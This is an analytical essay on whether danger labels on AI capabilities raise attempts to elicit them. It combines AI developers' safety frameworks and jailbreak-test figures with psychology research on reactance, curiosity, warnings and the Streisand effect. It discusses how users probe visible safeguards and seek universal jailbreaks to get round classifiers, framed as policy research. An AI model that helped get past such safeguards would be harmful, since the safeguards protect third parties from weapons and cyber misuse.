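# Does publicly labelling an AI capability as dangerous increase attempts to elicit it?

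## What the question asks and how it could be measured

Companies that build large AI models test them before release for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, especially with cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. Several publish their findings. A danger label is a public statement, by a developer or an authority, that a model or one of its capabilities is dangerous. Regulators, security staff and journalists read these statements, and so do people who would like to see the capability for themselves. The warning may deter some readers from trying to elicit the capability and give others the idea.

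The outcome to measure is the number of elicitation attempts. An elicitation attempt is a request, or a series of requests, intended to make a model show a restricted capability, whether or not it succeeds. A biology student's exam question that triggers a filter doesn't count, because the student wasn't trying to elicit the capability. Attempts by a hobbyist who wants to see whether they can get past the filter do count, even if the hobbyist doesn't want to hurt anybody, as do those by a security researcher whom the developer pays to try.

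### What developers publish and what users meet

Many danger labels come from capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. OpenAI will not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use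 a weapon with catastrophic potential. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

These policies began as voluntary documents. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that they have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices match the Californian and European rules. Large developers therefore have less and less room to say nothing, and their choice is more often about wording and timing.

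The test results usually appear in a system card, a long document that a developer issues with a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is typical in tone. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon, but could not replace rare expert talent. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use, and vetted organisations can get Mythos, which has looser safeguards. Anthropic kept this arrangement in November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A restricted release like this works as a danger label even before anyone reads the system card, because the reason for the restriction is easy to guess.

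Ordinary users see little of this. They encounter refusals, in which the model declines to do what they asked, or blocks by a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and replies and stops those it judges dangerous. Classifiers also block a lot of harmless content, partly on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to catch some requests it knows are probably benign, because this "safety margin" lets fewer harmful ones through. At the model's launch in June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) put the share of sessions in which the safeguards triggered at under 5% on average. In those cases, a less capable model answered instead.

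A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Many jailbreaks unblock only one specific behaviour, but developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which unblock a wide range of restricted behaviour.

### A warning, a refusal and a published method

People who argue about whether warnings backfire often mix together signals that reach different audiences and carry different information.

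A general warning reaches everybody at once. For example, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It gave transparency towards the public and the security community as its reason. Readers learned that the capability might exist, but not how to elicit it. A warning like this can change how many people know about the model, and how tempting or hopeless an attempt looks to them.

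A refusal reaches one person, who has already made a request, so it can only affect what that person does next. They may give up, rephrase, or go to another company's model. They also learn that this request was not allowed, and a patient user can exploit that by changing the request and watching what happens. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a statement Anthropic made in June 2026, after it decided to show users a group of Fable 5's safeguards that it had first hidden: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". A hidden safeguard gives the user no clear signal, so any comparison of how people react to refusals should include one.

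Disclosing a method also differs from labelling a capability as dangerous, because it tells people how to elicit the capability. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity has a separate score for this, called "discoverability". A technique that is already public gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly treats some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. A jump in attempts after somebody posts a working jailbreak is therefore evidence about the effect of publishing methods, but very little evidence about the effect of danger labels.

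### Attempts, successes and harm

The number of attempts in a given period is a product of three factors:

attempts = people aware × share who try × tries per person

Here "people aware" means people who know that the model has, or may have, the capability. The following example uses invented numbers to show why the factors need to be treated separately.

| | Before the label | After the label |
|---|---|---|
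| People aware | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Share who try | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| People who try | 5,000 | 12,000 |
| Tries per person | 4 | 4 |
| Attempts | 20,000 | 48,000 |

Suppose the share fell because the label deterred some people. Attempts still rose to 2.4 times their old level because three times as many people had heard of the capability. With an audience that large, the total would fall only if the share who try dropped below about 0.17%. So a psychologist who finds that warnings deter people and a security team that sees more attempts after a warning can both be right. The third factor may also change, for instance through reactance, the urge to regain a freedom that a person feels is under threat.

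The second factor, the share who try, can fall from 0.5% to 0.4% even if the label deters no one. If 0.5% of the original million people still try, that is 5,000 people. If 0.35% of the two million newcomers try, because they care less about the subject, that adds 7,000. The total is 12,000 out of three million, or 0.4%. To tell deterrence from a change of audience, a researcher has to follow the same people or compare groups that were alike to begin with.

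More attempts do not necessarily lead to more successes. A developer that announces a dangerous capability usually strengthens its safeguards too, and these can outweigh a rise in attempts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got past the model's own refusals therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%. If real attempts resembled those tests, they would have to rise almost fivefold before more of them got through. In the invented example, 8,200 requests would get past refusal before the label and about 4,100 after it. Real attempts will differ from a test set, and classifiers stop some requests that the model would answer.

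A successful jailbreak does not necessarily lead to harm, because it may produce only what a weaker model or a search engine would have supplied. Anthropic's severity scale therefore starts with "capability gain", meaning how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, and scoring stops if the gain is zero. Twelve thousand curious people who get nothing new out of a model may matter less than one competent group that does. Harm is also hard to count. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the use of AI-made content for scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, but finds that systematic data on how common and how severe such harms are remain limited.

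### Why a rise after an announcement proves little

Astra shows the difficulty. OpenAI published its first warning on August 7, 2026. On September 1, it confirmed that the model had reached the Critical threshold and limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. The news site Axios covered the announcement the same day in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release, repeated the label in its second sentence, and announced new protections against jailbreaks and new monitoring. If attempts rose between July and September, the cause could be the model on offer, the publicity, the label or the safeguards, because all four changed in that period.

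The effect of the label is especially hard to separate from the effect of the capability, because the capability is the reason a developer applies the label. Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare patients who took a strong drug with patients who did not, because the first group was sicker to start with. People who want to break into computers have a reason to try a model that is good at hacking, whether or not its developer labels that capability dangerous. Anthropic wrote that the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 make it "uniquely attractive to malicious actors".

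Researchers cannot see attempts directly. They see requests that some system flagged, and developers keep changing the system. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a rewritten classifier in August that, in the company's tests, diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Anyone using those diversions to measure attempts would have seen them fall sharply, even though users had not changed. A few weeks earlier, the company had adjusted the same model's cybersecurity classifier in the other direction and acknowledged that the new version would flag harmless coding requests more often. That change alone would look like an increase in attempted hacking.

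Developers also invite attempts. When Anthropic redeployed the model, it opened a programme for security researchers to submit possible jailbreaks. Each serious submission probably takes many attempts, and researchers make these in response to the invitation rather than a warning.

Astra's timetable partly separates the effect of the label from the effect of access to the model. The label became public on August 7, but the model was not released until September 3, so a jump in suspicious cyber requests to OpenAI's existing models in the days after August 7 could not have come from access to Astra. It might have come from press coverage. A developer deciding whether to make an announcement at all would count that coverage as part of the effect, while one choosing between two wordings would treat it as a confounder unless one wording was more likely to make headlines.

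### Two designs that could isolate the effect

The cleaner design is a randomised experiment. A developer randomly assigns users to see, for instance, a plain product description or the same description with a danger label, then counts their attempts over the following weeks. Because assignment is random, the groups have the same model, news and safeguards. The developer should use the same classifier throughout to judge every group's requests, and should include users who leave in the count.

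An experiment could test the refusal wordings catalogued in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a taxonomy of how language models refuse. They include the bare "I can't help with that", refusals softened by a hedge or introduced by an explanation, and refusals that condemn the request as immoral. An experimenter could also silently switch users to a weaker model, though users may resent the deception if they find out. The experiment could also vary how often people are refused. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) notes that earlier work found that explanations improve how users perceive refusals, but paid little attention to frequency. Its own questions concern whether users find a refusing system's other answers more accurate. These are measures of attitude, and a user who thinks well of a refusal may still try again.

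To detect, by the usual statistical standards, a fall from 0.5% to 0.4% in the share of users who try to elicit the capability, an experiment would need about 70,000 users in each group. That is feasible for a large developer but not for most university laboratories. Tests of refusal wording would probably need fewer people, since users whom a model has just refused are much more likely to try again than the average user is to try at all.

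Such an experiment cannot measure the effect of public awareness, because a developer can vary the text that its own users see but cannot show a newspaper headline to a random half of the public. It would also miss displacement, where a would-be misuser switches to a less protected tool instead of giving up, because that person would look deterred in the developer's records.

The other design can capture awareness. Researchers track attempts on a model before and after it receives a danger label, and on a similar, unlabelled model over the same weeks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that attempts rise from 20,000 to 48,000 on the labelled model, a factor of 2.4, and from 15,000 to 27,000 on the other, a factor of 1.8. The second factor estimates how much attempts on the labelled model would have risen anyway. Dividing 2.4 by 1.8 gives about 1.33, so the label would have increased attempts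 by roughly a third.

This calculation works only if the two series would have followed the same trend without the label, and if the label doesn't affect attempts on the comparison model. Either assumption could be wrong. If the warning pushes misusers from the labelled model to the unlabelled one, attempts fall on the first and rise on the second, and the calculation exaggerates the deterrence. If the publicity makes readers curious about AI hacking in general, attempts rise on both models and the calculation misses part of the effect.

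A suitable comparison model is also hard to find, because a model of equal ability would normally carry the same label. The best candidates are close to a threshold, where developers are unsure and two similar models could be labelled differently. An even better test would be a case where a developer labelled a model that people had been using for months, without releasing a new version or changing the safeguards in the same weeks.

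## How warnings change what people want

A danger label can make a capability look more or less desirable, and so change the share of people who try to elicit it. Psychologists have tested warnings about television programmes, food, video games, disturbing images and drugs. Much of this work starts from two theories that make opposite predictions.

### Forbidden fruit and tainted fruit

The American psychologist Jack Brehm published his theory of reactance in 1966. It applies when a person believes they are free to do something and somebody threatens that freedom, for instance with a ban or with advice that feels like an order. The threat puts the person in an unpleasant state of arousal, called reactance, which they try to end by getting the freedom back. Somebody who never thought they had the freedom should feel no reactance. The most direct way to get the freedom back is to do the forbidden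 thing, but the person may also simply come to value it more. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) describes an early experiment in which people rated a record as much more desirable after learning that they could not choose it as a gift.

One prediction is that people will want a product less after a warning that it could hurt them. Psychologists call this the tainted-fruit effect, and they call the opposite, where the warning makes the product more attractive, the forbidden-fruit effect. *Effects of Warning and Information Labels on Consumption* (Bushman, 1998) explains why the two theories conflict over warnings from an authority such as the US Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesperson on public health. An expert source should make a warning more off-putting if people treat it as information about a risk, but a powerful source should make it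 more provoking if they treat it as pressure.

### Labels on violent television

Brad Bushman and Angela Stack tested the two predictions in 1996 with 360 American college students, half of them men. The students read one-paragraph descriptions of twelve films and rated how much they wanted to watch them. Warnings made the violent films more attractive. Students were more drawn to films with warnings than to films with labels that only described the content, especially when the warning came from the Surgeon General. Reactance theory predicts this stronger effect from an authoritative source.

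*Forbidden or Promising Fruit?* (Decock and Van Looy, 2011) summarises a Dutch experiment with 310 children and teenagers, in which age and violence labels made video games more appealing. The effect was stronger in participants who scored high on aggressiveness or on reactance, here meaning a general tendency to resent being told what to do.

*Effects of Warning and Information Labels on Attraction to Television Violence* (Bushman, 2006) repeated the test on 900 people aged 9 to 77. They read programme descriptions with a warning label, an information label or no label, and rated how much they wanted to watch each programme. Both labels describe the content, but only the warning label also gives advice. Warnings made violent programmes more attractive in all five age groups, and information labels did not.

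Bushman writes that warnings "drew people of all ages to violent TV programs", but he measured only what people said they wanted to watch. The films were fictitious, so nobody could have watched them, and the study does not show that warnings increase viewing.

The effect on adults is also less certain than the 2006 study suggests. In 2003, Bushman and Joanne Cantor pooled earlier experiments on television, films, games and music. According to *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents* (Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof, 2012), the pooled results showed that ratings and warnings put off children under 8, attracted older children and young people up to about 22, and did not attract people above that age. The effect came almost entirely from males, with an average size of 0.25 compared with 0.003 for females.

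Most statements in a system card resemble information labels, because they describe what a model can do without telling the reader how to behave. A refusal is closer to a ban. If the television results carry over to AI, refusals should provoke more reactance than announcements do. Pavey and colleagues (2021) similarly suggest that persuasive messages provoke more reactance when they tell people what not to do than when they tell them what to do, because being told what not to do feels more binding and leaves people fewer options.

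### Choosing as well as wanting

In a 1998 experiment, Bushman told 360 students that they were taking part in a taste test of cream cheese. A third saw labels giving the percentage of calories from fat. Another third saw the same figures followed by a warning from the Surgeon General that fatty food increases the risk of heart disease. The rest saw no labels. The students rated how much they wanted to taste full-fat, reduced-fat and fat-free versions, then chose one to eat.

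The table gives his results as Cohen's d, the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread between people (the standard deviation). Researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small.

| Comparison | Wanting the full-fat cheese | Choosing a fattier cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Information label against no label | lower, d = 0.27 | lower, d = 0.22 |
| Warning against no label | no significant difference | lower, d = 0.24 |
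| Warning against information label | higher, d = 0.18 (not quite significant) | no difference, d = 0.03 |

Students who saw the warning did not want the full-fat cheese significantly more than students who saw no label, so Bushman's conclusion that the warning "only made them want to eat the fatty product more" is too strong. A better reading is that the fat percentage made the cheese less appealing and the warning cancelled some or all of that effect. When students chose, both labels steered them towards leaner cheese by about the same amount. A researcher who had only asked students what they wanted would have missed the warning's deterrent effect.

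People obeyed a warning about cheese, although warnings about television attract them. Bushman's explanation is that people readily believe television violence harms other viewers but not themselves, whereas hardly anybody believes their own arteries are safe from fat. An AI danger label is more like the television warning, and perhaps an extreme case, because the danger is mainly to third parties. A curious user who reads that a model could help someone make a weapon learns of no risk to their own health. They may fear losing their account or getting into trouble with the police, or may not want to help anyone do harm, but those are different deterrents from the one Bushman tested.

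The students also had two leaner cheeses in front of them, so they gave up very little by obeying the warning. Someone who tries to get past a safeguard for the challenge has no equally easy substitute.

### Labels of normal size

Gosselt and colleagues suspected that the earlier experiments had exaggerated the forbidden-fruit effect. Participants in those studies usually read a short description of a film or game next to a label that was hard to miss. Bushman, for example, printed his label in bold capitals between asterisks. A real cover also has a picture, a title and a blurb, and its warning is only a small symbol in the corner.

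Researchers showed 322 Dutch pupils aged 9 to 11 and 335 aged 13 to 15 the covers of real but little-known DVDs and games. They randomly varied the age symbols and whether the covers carried warnings about violence, sex and abusive language. Each pupil rated how appealing the products looked from 1 to 10.

The age symbols made no difference to the average rating, which was 6.00 without a symbol, 6.02 with a symbol showing that the pupil was old enough, and 6.01 with one showing that they were too young. Covers scored 5.94 with content warnings and 6.08 without them, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among the younger children, the warnings clearly reduced the appeal, from 6.45 to 6.12. Gosselt and colleagues also found no forbidden-fruit effect among the 270 pupils who scored relatively high on both reactance and sensation seeking. Their sample gave them an 85% chance of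 detecting even the smallest effect in Bushman and Cantor's review.

Some pupils may not have noticed the symbols, although the younger children's reaction suggests that many did. Realistic covers may not be the whole explanation, because Decock and Van Looy also used them, and the 20 minors among their 41 participants still chose labelled covers more often than unlabelled ones. The adults showed no such preference. But that experiment was very small, and each participant made 240 choices between the same six covers with changing labels, which must have made the labels hard to ignore.

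If the prominence of a danger label matters, so does where people see it. A paragraph in the middle of a system card is easy to miss, like a small symbol on a crowded cover. A headline about a model deemed too dangerous to release is closer to a label in bold capitals, because many readers will know almost nothing else about the model.

Small average effects like these could still make a large difference to the number of elicitation attempts, because so few people try. Suppose that the desire to see a capability follows a bell curve across the public, and that only the keenest 0.5% act on it. If a warning raised everyone's desire by 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists call a small effect, about 0.9% would want it enough to act, nearly twice as many. If the warning lowered everyone's desire by the same amount, about 0.3% would, close to half as many.

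This calculation assumes that the keenest people respond like everybody else, but they may not. *Rebels for a Reason* (Schumpe and Leander, 2025) describes a pilot study by Schumpe in which researchers pointed out the consequences of people's harmful behaviour. People with a weak commitment to their goal became less willing to go on, but strongly committed people became more willing. If danger labels work the same way, they would put off casual users and encourage the few determined ones, who matter most. One pilot study is weak evidence for this, and experiments on students and schoolchildren can't settle it because they include hardly anyone that determined.

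### Curiosity without a ban

People also seek out unpleasant things that nobody has told them to avoid. *The Pandora Effect* (Hsee and Ruan, 2016) argues that this comes from a basic wish to resolve uncertainty, which people can act on even when they expect the result to be bad.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes* describes four experiments. In one, 54 students waited in a laboratory with pens that the researchers said were left over from another study. The students could click the pens to pass the time, but some gave an electric shock. For some students, red stickers marked the five pens that gave a shock and green stickers marked the five that didn't. These students clicked about three pens on average. The others saw ten pens with yellow stickers, knew only that some had batteries, and clicked about five. A second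 experiment, with ten pens of each colour, confirmed the result.

Hsee and Ruan gave participants a screen with 48 buttons that played either running water or fingernails on a chalkboard. People whose buttons mostly had a question mark clicked about 39, while people whose buttons mostly named the sound clicked 28. Those who clicked more felt worse afterwards. In an online experiment with hidden pictures of insects, uncertainty again led to more clicks, but people clicked less if they first had to predict how they would feel.

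No one in these experiments was defying a rule, so curiosity is a separate cause from reactance. Reactance should grow with how hard a warning pressures people, and curiosity with how much it leaves unanswered, so a vague danger label should arouse more curiosity than a precise one. OpenAI left a large question open in August 2026 when it said it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra.

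Curiosity may also affect the number of tries per person. Clicking a pen shows whether it gives a shock, but after a refusal, the user still doesn't know whether the model could have done what they asked, so someone who is only curious has a reason to try again. Getting past a safeguard, unlike clicking a pen, may take skill and time and involve breaking rules. These experiments show how people behave when satisfying their curiosity takes almost no effort and risks only a mild shock. In Chicago Booth's *Why Curiosity Gets the Better of Us*, Hsee asks whether scientists develop new weapons of mass destruction partly out of curiosity, but the experiments can't answer that question.

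Trigger warnings, which alert people to distressing material before they see it, offer a test with more everyday content. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) pooled the available experiments. Warnings made people more anxious beforehand but didn't change how they felt about the material once they saw it. In most of the studies, warnings had no effect on whether people looked, but under some conditions they made people more likely to look. The British Psychological Society's *Do trigger warnings work as intended?* gives examples of participants who passed up the chance to skip a distressing text or clicked to uncover distressing images.

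Life in Mind's *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* summarises an earlier version of the meta-analysis, which covered 12 reports. The effect of warnings on avoidance was d = 0.06 (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.21), so a small effect in either direction is possible and a large one is unlikely. Warnings increased distress before viewing (d = 0.43), so people evidently noticed the warnings, even though this didn't make them avoid the material.

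The Independent has since reported on a study in which 261 people aged 17 to 25 kept a diary for a week, noting each trigger warning they saw on social media and whether they went on to look. Bridgland went further than before, commenting that warnings seem to create a forbidden-fruit effect "for many people". The diaries record what people did after a warning, but not what they would have done without one, so the pooled experiments are better evidence about cause and effect.

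### An anti-drug campaign that may have backfired

Between 1998 and 2004 the US government spent nearly $1 billion on the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign, which aimed to stop young people from starting or continuing to use drugs. Hornik, Jacobsohn and colleagues evaluated it for Congress in *Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on youths* (2008). They interviewed a nationally representative sample four times over five years, starting with 8,117 young people and ending with 5,126. They asked participants how often they had seen anti-drug advertisements, what they thought of marijuana and whether they used it.

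Nearly all the participants had seen the advertisements, typically two or three a week. Most of the analyses showed no effect, and the exceptions were in the opposite direction to the one intended. *The Best Laid Plans* (Hornik and Jacobsohn, 2009) gives an example from young people who did not use marijuana. Among those who saw fewer than four advertisements a month, 82.3% said in the next round of interviews that they definitely intended to avoid the drug, compared with 78.4% of those who saw twelve or more. In one round, more exposure also predicted a slightly higher chance of starting to use marijuana by the next interview. The association was 0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1, with a confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.22, so it was barely distinguishable from zero.

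The researchers could not randomly assign who saw the advertisements. They adjusted for many differences between participants and measured exposure before attitudes, so they could be more confident about which came first. But young people who see a lot of advertising may differ from others in ways the surveys did not record. Hornik and Jacobsohn call the evidence of harm tentative.

One proposed explanation other than reactance is that an advertisement against marijuana also implies that enough young people use it for the government to worry. Viewers may have concluded that their peers were smoking it and become more willing to try it themselves. The official 2006 report, quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Evaluation Shows Poor Results for ONDCP Youth Antidrug Media Campaign*, also named beliefs about other young people's marijuana use as the possible link.

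If the campaign backfired by making drug use look normal, a warning about an AI model carries more of the same risk when it reports that many people have tried to misuse the model. "This model could help an attacker break into a network" describes only the model. Adding "We blocked thousands of attempts to make it do so last month" is meant to reassure readers, but it also shows them that many other people are trying.

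Hornik and Jacobsohn say the campaign generally had no effect because young Americans had already heard its message many times at school, at home and in the media. The advertisements added about a minute a week to that exposure. Many people may first hear of a new AI capability through a warning about it, so the campaign's null results are a poor guide to how much effect such a warning could have.

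### Restrictions that might not hold

People accept many bans, even though bans can provoke them. Laurin and colleagues proposed that the response depends on whether a restriction is absolute, meaning complete, certain and permanent. When people can't do anything about a restriction, they rationalise it, or talk themselves into accepting it. When it might not hold, they resist. In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With*, Kristin Laurin explains that wanting the restricted thing more is useful if it motivates you to fight for something you might get back, and pointless otherwise.

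The researchers tested this on 76 undergraduates, who all read that lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. Some also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the change would definitely happen. Others read that it would happen if most officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with students who read only the safety message, those told the change was certain liked lower limits more. Those told it was merely likely liked them less, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The effects came from students who drove often, while those who rarely drove hardly reacted.

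A follow-up study asked 258 American adults about a ban on using a phone while driving. Half read about a ban in the United States and half about one in India, to test whether people were defending their own freedom. Compared with people who read about no ban, those who thought the U.S. ban was certain said that using a phone while driving mattered less to them. Those who thought officials might still vote it down said it mattered more, even when the chance of that was small. The Indian ban had no significant effect on attitudes.

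The experiments were small, with 258 people across eight conditions, or about 32 in each. They measured attitudes rather than behaviour, and tested only uncertainty about whether a law would pass. Laurin and colleagues also count a restriction as non-absolute if it exempts some people, lasts for a limited time or is hard to enforce, but they didn't test any of these.

Schumpe and Leander explain that, in Brehm's later work on motivation, people put the most energy into a goal that is important to them and difficult but possible to reach. Reactance should therefore be weak when getting around a restriction is either trivially easy or impossible.

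None of these researchers studied AI models, so applying their findings to AI is an inference. If a company announced that it would never release a certain model to anyone, the restriction would be close to absolute, and most people should lose interest. Few withheld models are restricted that completely. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after its first warning, and vetted organisations can use Anthropic's Mythos. Because these restrictions are temporary or have exceptions, the theory predicts that they make people want the model more. People can also act on that desire, since someone who can't get Mythos can try to get past the safeguards on Fable, which is the same model.

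A released model with a safeguard that users sometimes beat would probably attract more attempts than a withheld model. The restriction is hard to enforce, each public jailbreak reminds users of this, and anyone with an account can try. The prediction is strongest for a safeguard that users consider difficult but possible to beat. If users believed that a safeguard always held, most would probably stop trying, even if a few clever attacks would have succeeded.

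The theory also predicts that reactance will be concentrated among people who already value the restricted use or the freedom to ask a model anything, such as security researchers, biologists whose ordinary questions the classifiers block, and hobbyists who test models for fun. In the speed-limit experiment, only the frequent drivers cared. Most people have never wanted an AI model's help with a pathogen or a cyberattack, so a warning should provoke little reactance in them.

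It may matter to users whether a developer removes an ability they already had or never offers it. Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013), in *Response to restrictive policies*, report that people reacted favourably to restrictive policies if nothing drew their attention to the restriction. Users notice when a model starts refusing requests it answered last week, whereas a new model launched with the same safeguards takes nothing away from them. If reactance drives elicitation attempts, tightening the safeguards on a model already in use should therefore produce more attempts per user than launching a comparable model with those safeguards.

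## How restriction draws public attention

Psychologists who test warnings show one to every participant, so their experiments can't measure how many people a warning would reach. Outside the laboratory, an attempt to suppress information can bring it more attention than it would otherwise have had, which is known as the Streisand effect. If this happened with an AI capability, more people would know about it, and possibly more would try to elicit it.

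### A photograph of a house

The Streisand effect takes its name from a lawsuit described in *The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire* (Jansen and Martin, 2015). The California Coastal Records Project had put thousands of photographs of the coastline online, including one that showed the singer Barbra Streisand's mansion in Malibu. In February 2003 she sued for invasion of privacy, seeking $50 million from the photographer, Kenneth Adelman, and a company that sold photos online. Before the lawsuit, the photo had six downloads, two of them by her lawyers. Within a month of the publicity, it had more than 420,000. A court dismissed the case that December.

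A celebrity demanding $50 million from a photographer is a good story even for people with no interest in the coast, and every report told readers that the photo existed. The lawsuit also suggested that the photo was worth seeing. Margaret Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, said in an interview with Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, that visible censorship signals that a government is trying to hide something. Some people also spread the material in protest, which is one form reactance can take. After the US government pressed internet companies to cut off the website WikiLeaks in 2010, activists set up hundreds of copies of the site.

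In 2009, the commodity trader Trafigura obtained an injunction that stopped the British newspaper the *Guardian* from reporting a question asked in Parliament about toxic waste, or even saying that the injunction existed. The paper announced only that it could not report a parliamentary question. That gave readers enough to investigate, and overnight Twitter users identified the company, the politician and the question. Trafigura gave up by midday.

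Unlike Streisand, who wanted nobody to look, a developer that publishes a danger label wants regulators and security staff to pay attention. More attention is a problem for the developer only if it leads to more attempts to elicit the capability.

### Suppression that nobody hears about

Famous cases can't show how often restriction backfires, because the public usually hears about suppression only when it fails. Jansen and Martin point out that anyone who studies only the failures has no control group. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose that 10 of every 10,000 attempts at suppression backfire, and that the public hears about all 10 but only 10 of the other 9,990. An observer would count 20 cases and conclude that suppression backfires half the time, when the true rate is one in a thousand.

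Jansen and Martin think that the powerful side usually wins. They compare the distribution of information to an onion, with a few well-informed people at the core and larger, less informed groups in each layer further out. Censors can succeed without complete secrecy, as long as the outer layers know nothing. For example, in 1996 the New Zealand investigator Nicky Hager published a detailed exposé of Echelon, a surveillance system run by the United States and four allies. The exposé reached a small audience, and most of the public knew nothing about the system until Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013.

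According to Jansen and Martin, censors reduce outrage in five ways. They hide the censorship, disparage the person they censor, interpret events in their own favour, use official procedures that look fair, and intimidate or reward the people involved. Streisand couldn't do much of this because her lawsuit was public. The huge sum she asked for might have frightened Adelman into giving way in private, but it made her look unreasonable once people knew about it.

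In some of the successful cases, censors only had to hide the censorship. A developer that publishes a danger label can't rely on secrecy. But a developer could instead restrict a capability without telling anyone, for instance by training the model not to use it, and outsiders might never find out. A list of known AI restrictions would therefore overrepresent those that got attention, just as a list of known censorship cases does.

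### What happened when governments blocked websites

Nabi (2014), in *Resistance Censorship is Futile*, tried to measure the effect of website blocks in Pakistan and Turkey rather than rely on anecdotes. His data give only weak support to his claim that the blocks did not affect websites' popularity. Pakistan blocked YouTube indefinitely in September 2012. YouTube was the country's fourth most visited website in the last ranking he found from before the block, and between ninth and eleventh in the five rankings from afterwards. Many people clearly got round the block, but the fall suggests that many others didn't. In Turkey, YouTube ranked eighth in two months of 2009, during a 30-month ban, and third in 2011, after the ban had ended.

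Nabi's search data fit the Streisand effect better. Pakistan blocked YouTube in February 2008 over the film *Fitna*, and Google searches for the film then spiked there. In Turkey, searches for "Haramzadeler", a Twitter user leaking recordings of the prime minister, peaked in January 2014, the month the government blocked the audio site SoundCloud. In two other cases the upload and the block fell in the same week, so Nabi couldn't tell whether the block caused the interest or the interest caused the block. The same doubt applies to the clearer cases, because a scandal big enough to make a government block a website would also make people search for information about the scandal.

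China's block of Instagram gave Roberts and her co-author Will Hobbs a cleaner test. The government blocked the site without warning on September 29, 2014, during mass protests in Hong Kong. People in mainland China then needed a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through a computer abroad, to keep using it. In Hobbs and Roberts's sample of posts tagged with a location in mainland China, the number of people posting to Instagram on an average day fell from 6,368 to 3,376. Instagram therefore lost nearly half its active users there and gained no new ones, the opposite of a Streisand effect.

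The Instagram block also led people in mainland China to use other blocked sites, which the government can't have wanted. People who installed a VPN to get Instagram back could also visit sites that the government had blocked for years. One VPN app rose from 1,229th to sixth place among iPhone downloads in China overnight. Twitter sign-ups from mainland China rose by more than 600% that day, and views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages also surged. Twitter use did not jump in Hong Kong, where people could use the site freely, so interest in the protests is unlikely to explain the rise.

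Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. It only requires people to miss something they were used to, not to be angry with the censor or curious about what is forbidden. Hobbs and Roberts expect the effect to be strongest when a block is sudden, people have no good substitute for what they lost, and they are unlikely to be punished for getting round the block.

Something similar could happen with AI models. A programmer who keeps running into a new safety classifier during ordinary work might look for a jailbreak just to get the work done. A universal jailbreak would also unblock everything else, as a VPN does. Habit, like reactance, is therefore a reason to expect more attempts when a developer tightens the safeguards on a model already in use. The effect should be smaller than it was for Instagram, because the programmer can often switch to another company's model and may lose their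 account if the developer notices the jailbreak.

### Banned books

The best evidence for a Streisand effect comes from American libraries. *Book Bans in American Libraries* (Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues, 2025) used lending figures from 38 states for January 2021 to June 2022, when school districts and public libraries were removing unusually many books about race, gender and sexuality. It compared the 25 most frequently banned titles with 349 books on other subjects that people had borrowed about equally often. The comparison ran from four months before a title's first ban to six months after. Lending of the two groups followed similar trends before the bans, but afterwards lending of the banned titles rose by about 12% relative to the others.

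Lending of the banned books rose by about 11% even in states without bans, so people responded to news from elsewhere. Each ban covered only one school district or library system, and most readers who heard about it could still borrow the book locally. The researchers could not see what happened in the libraries that removed the books, and they warn that their results do not show what a national ban would do.

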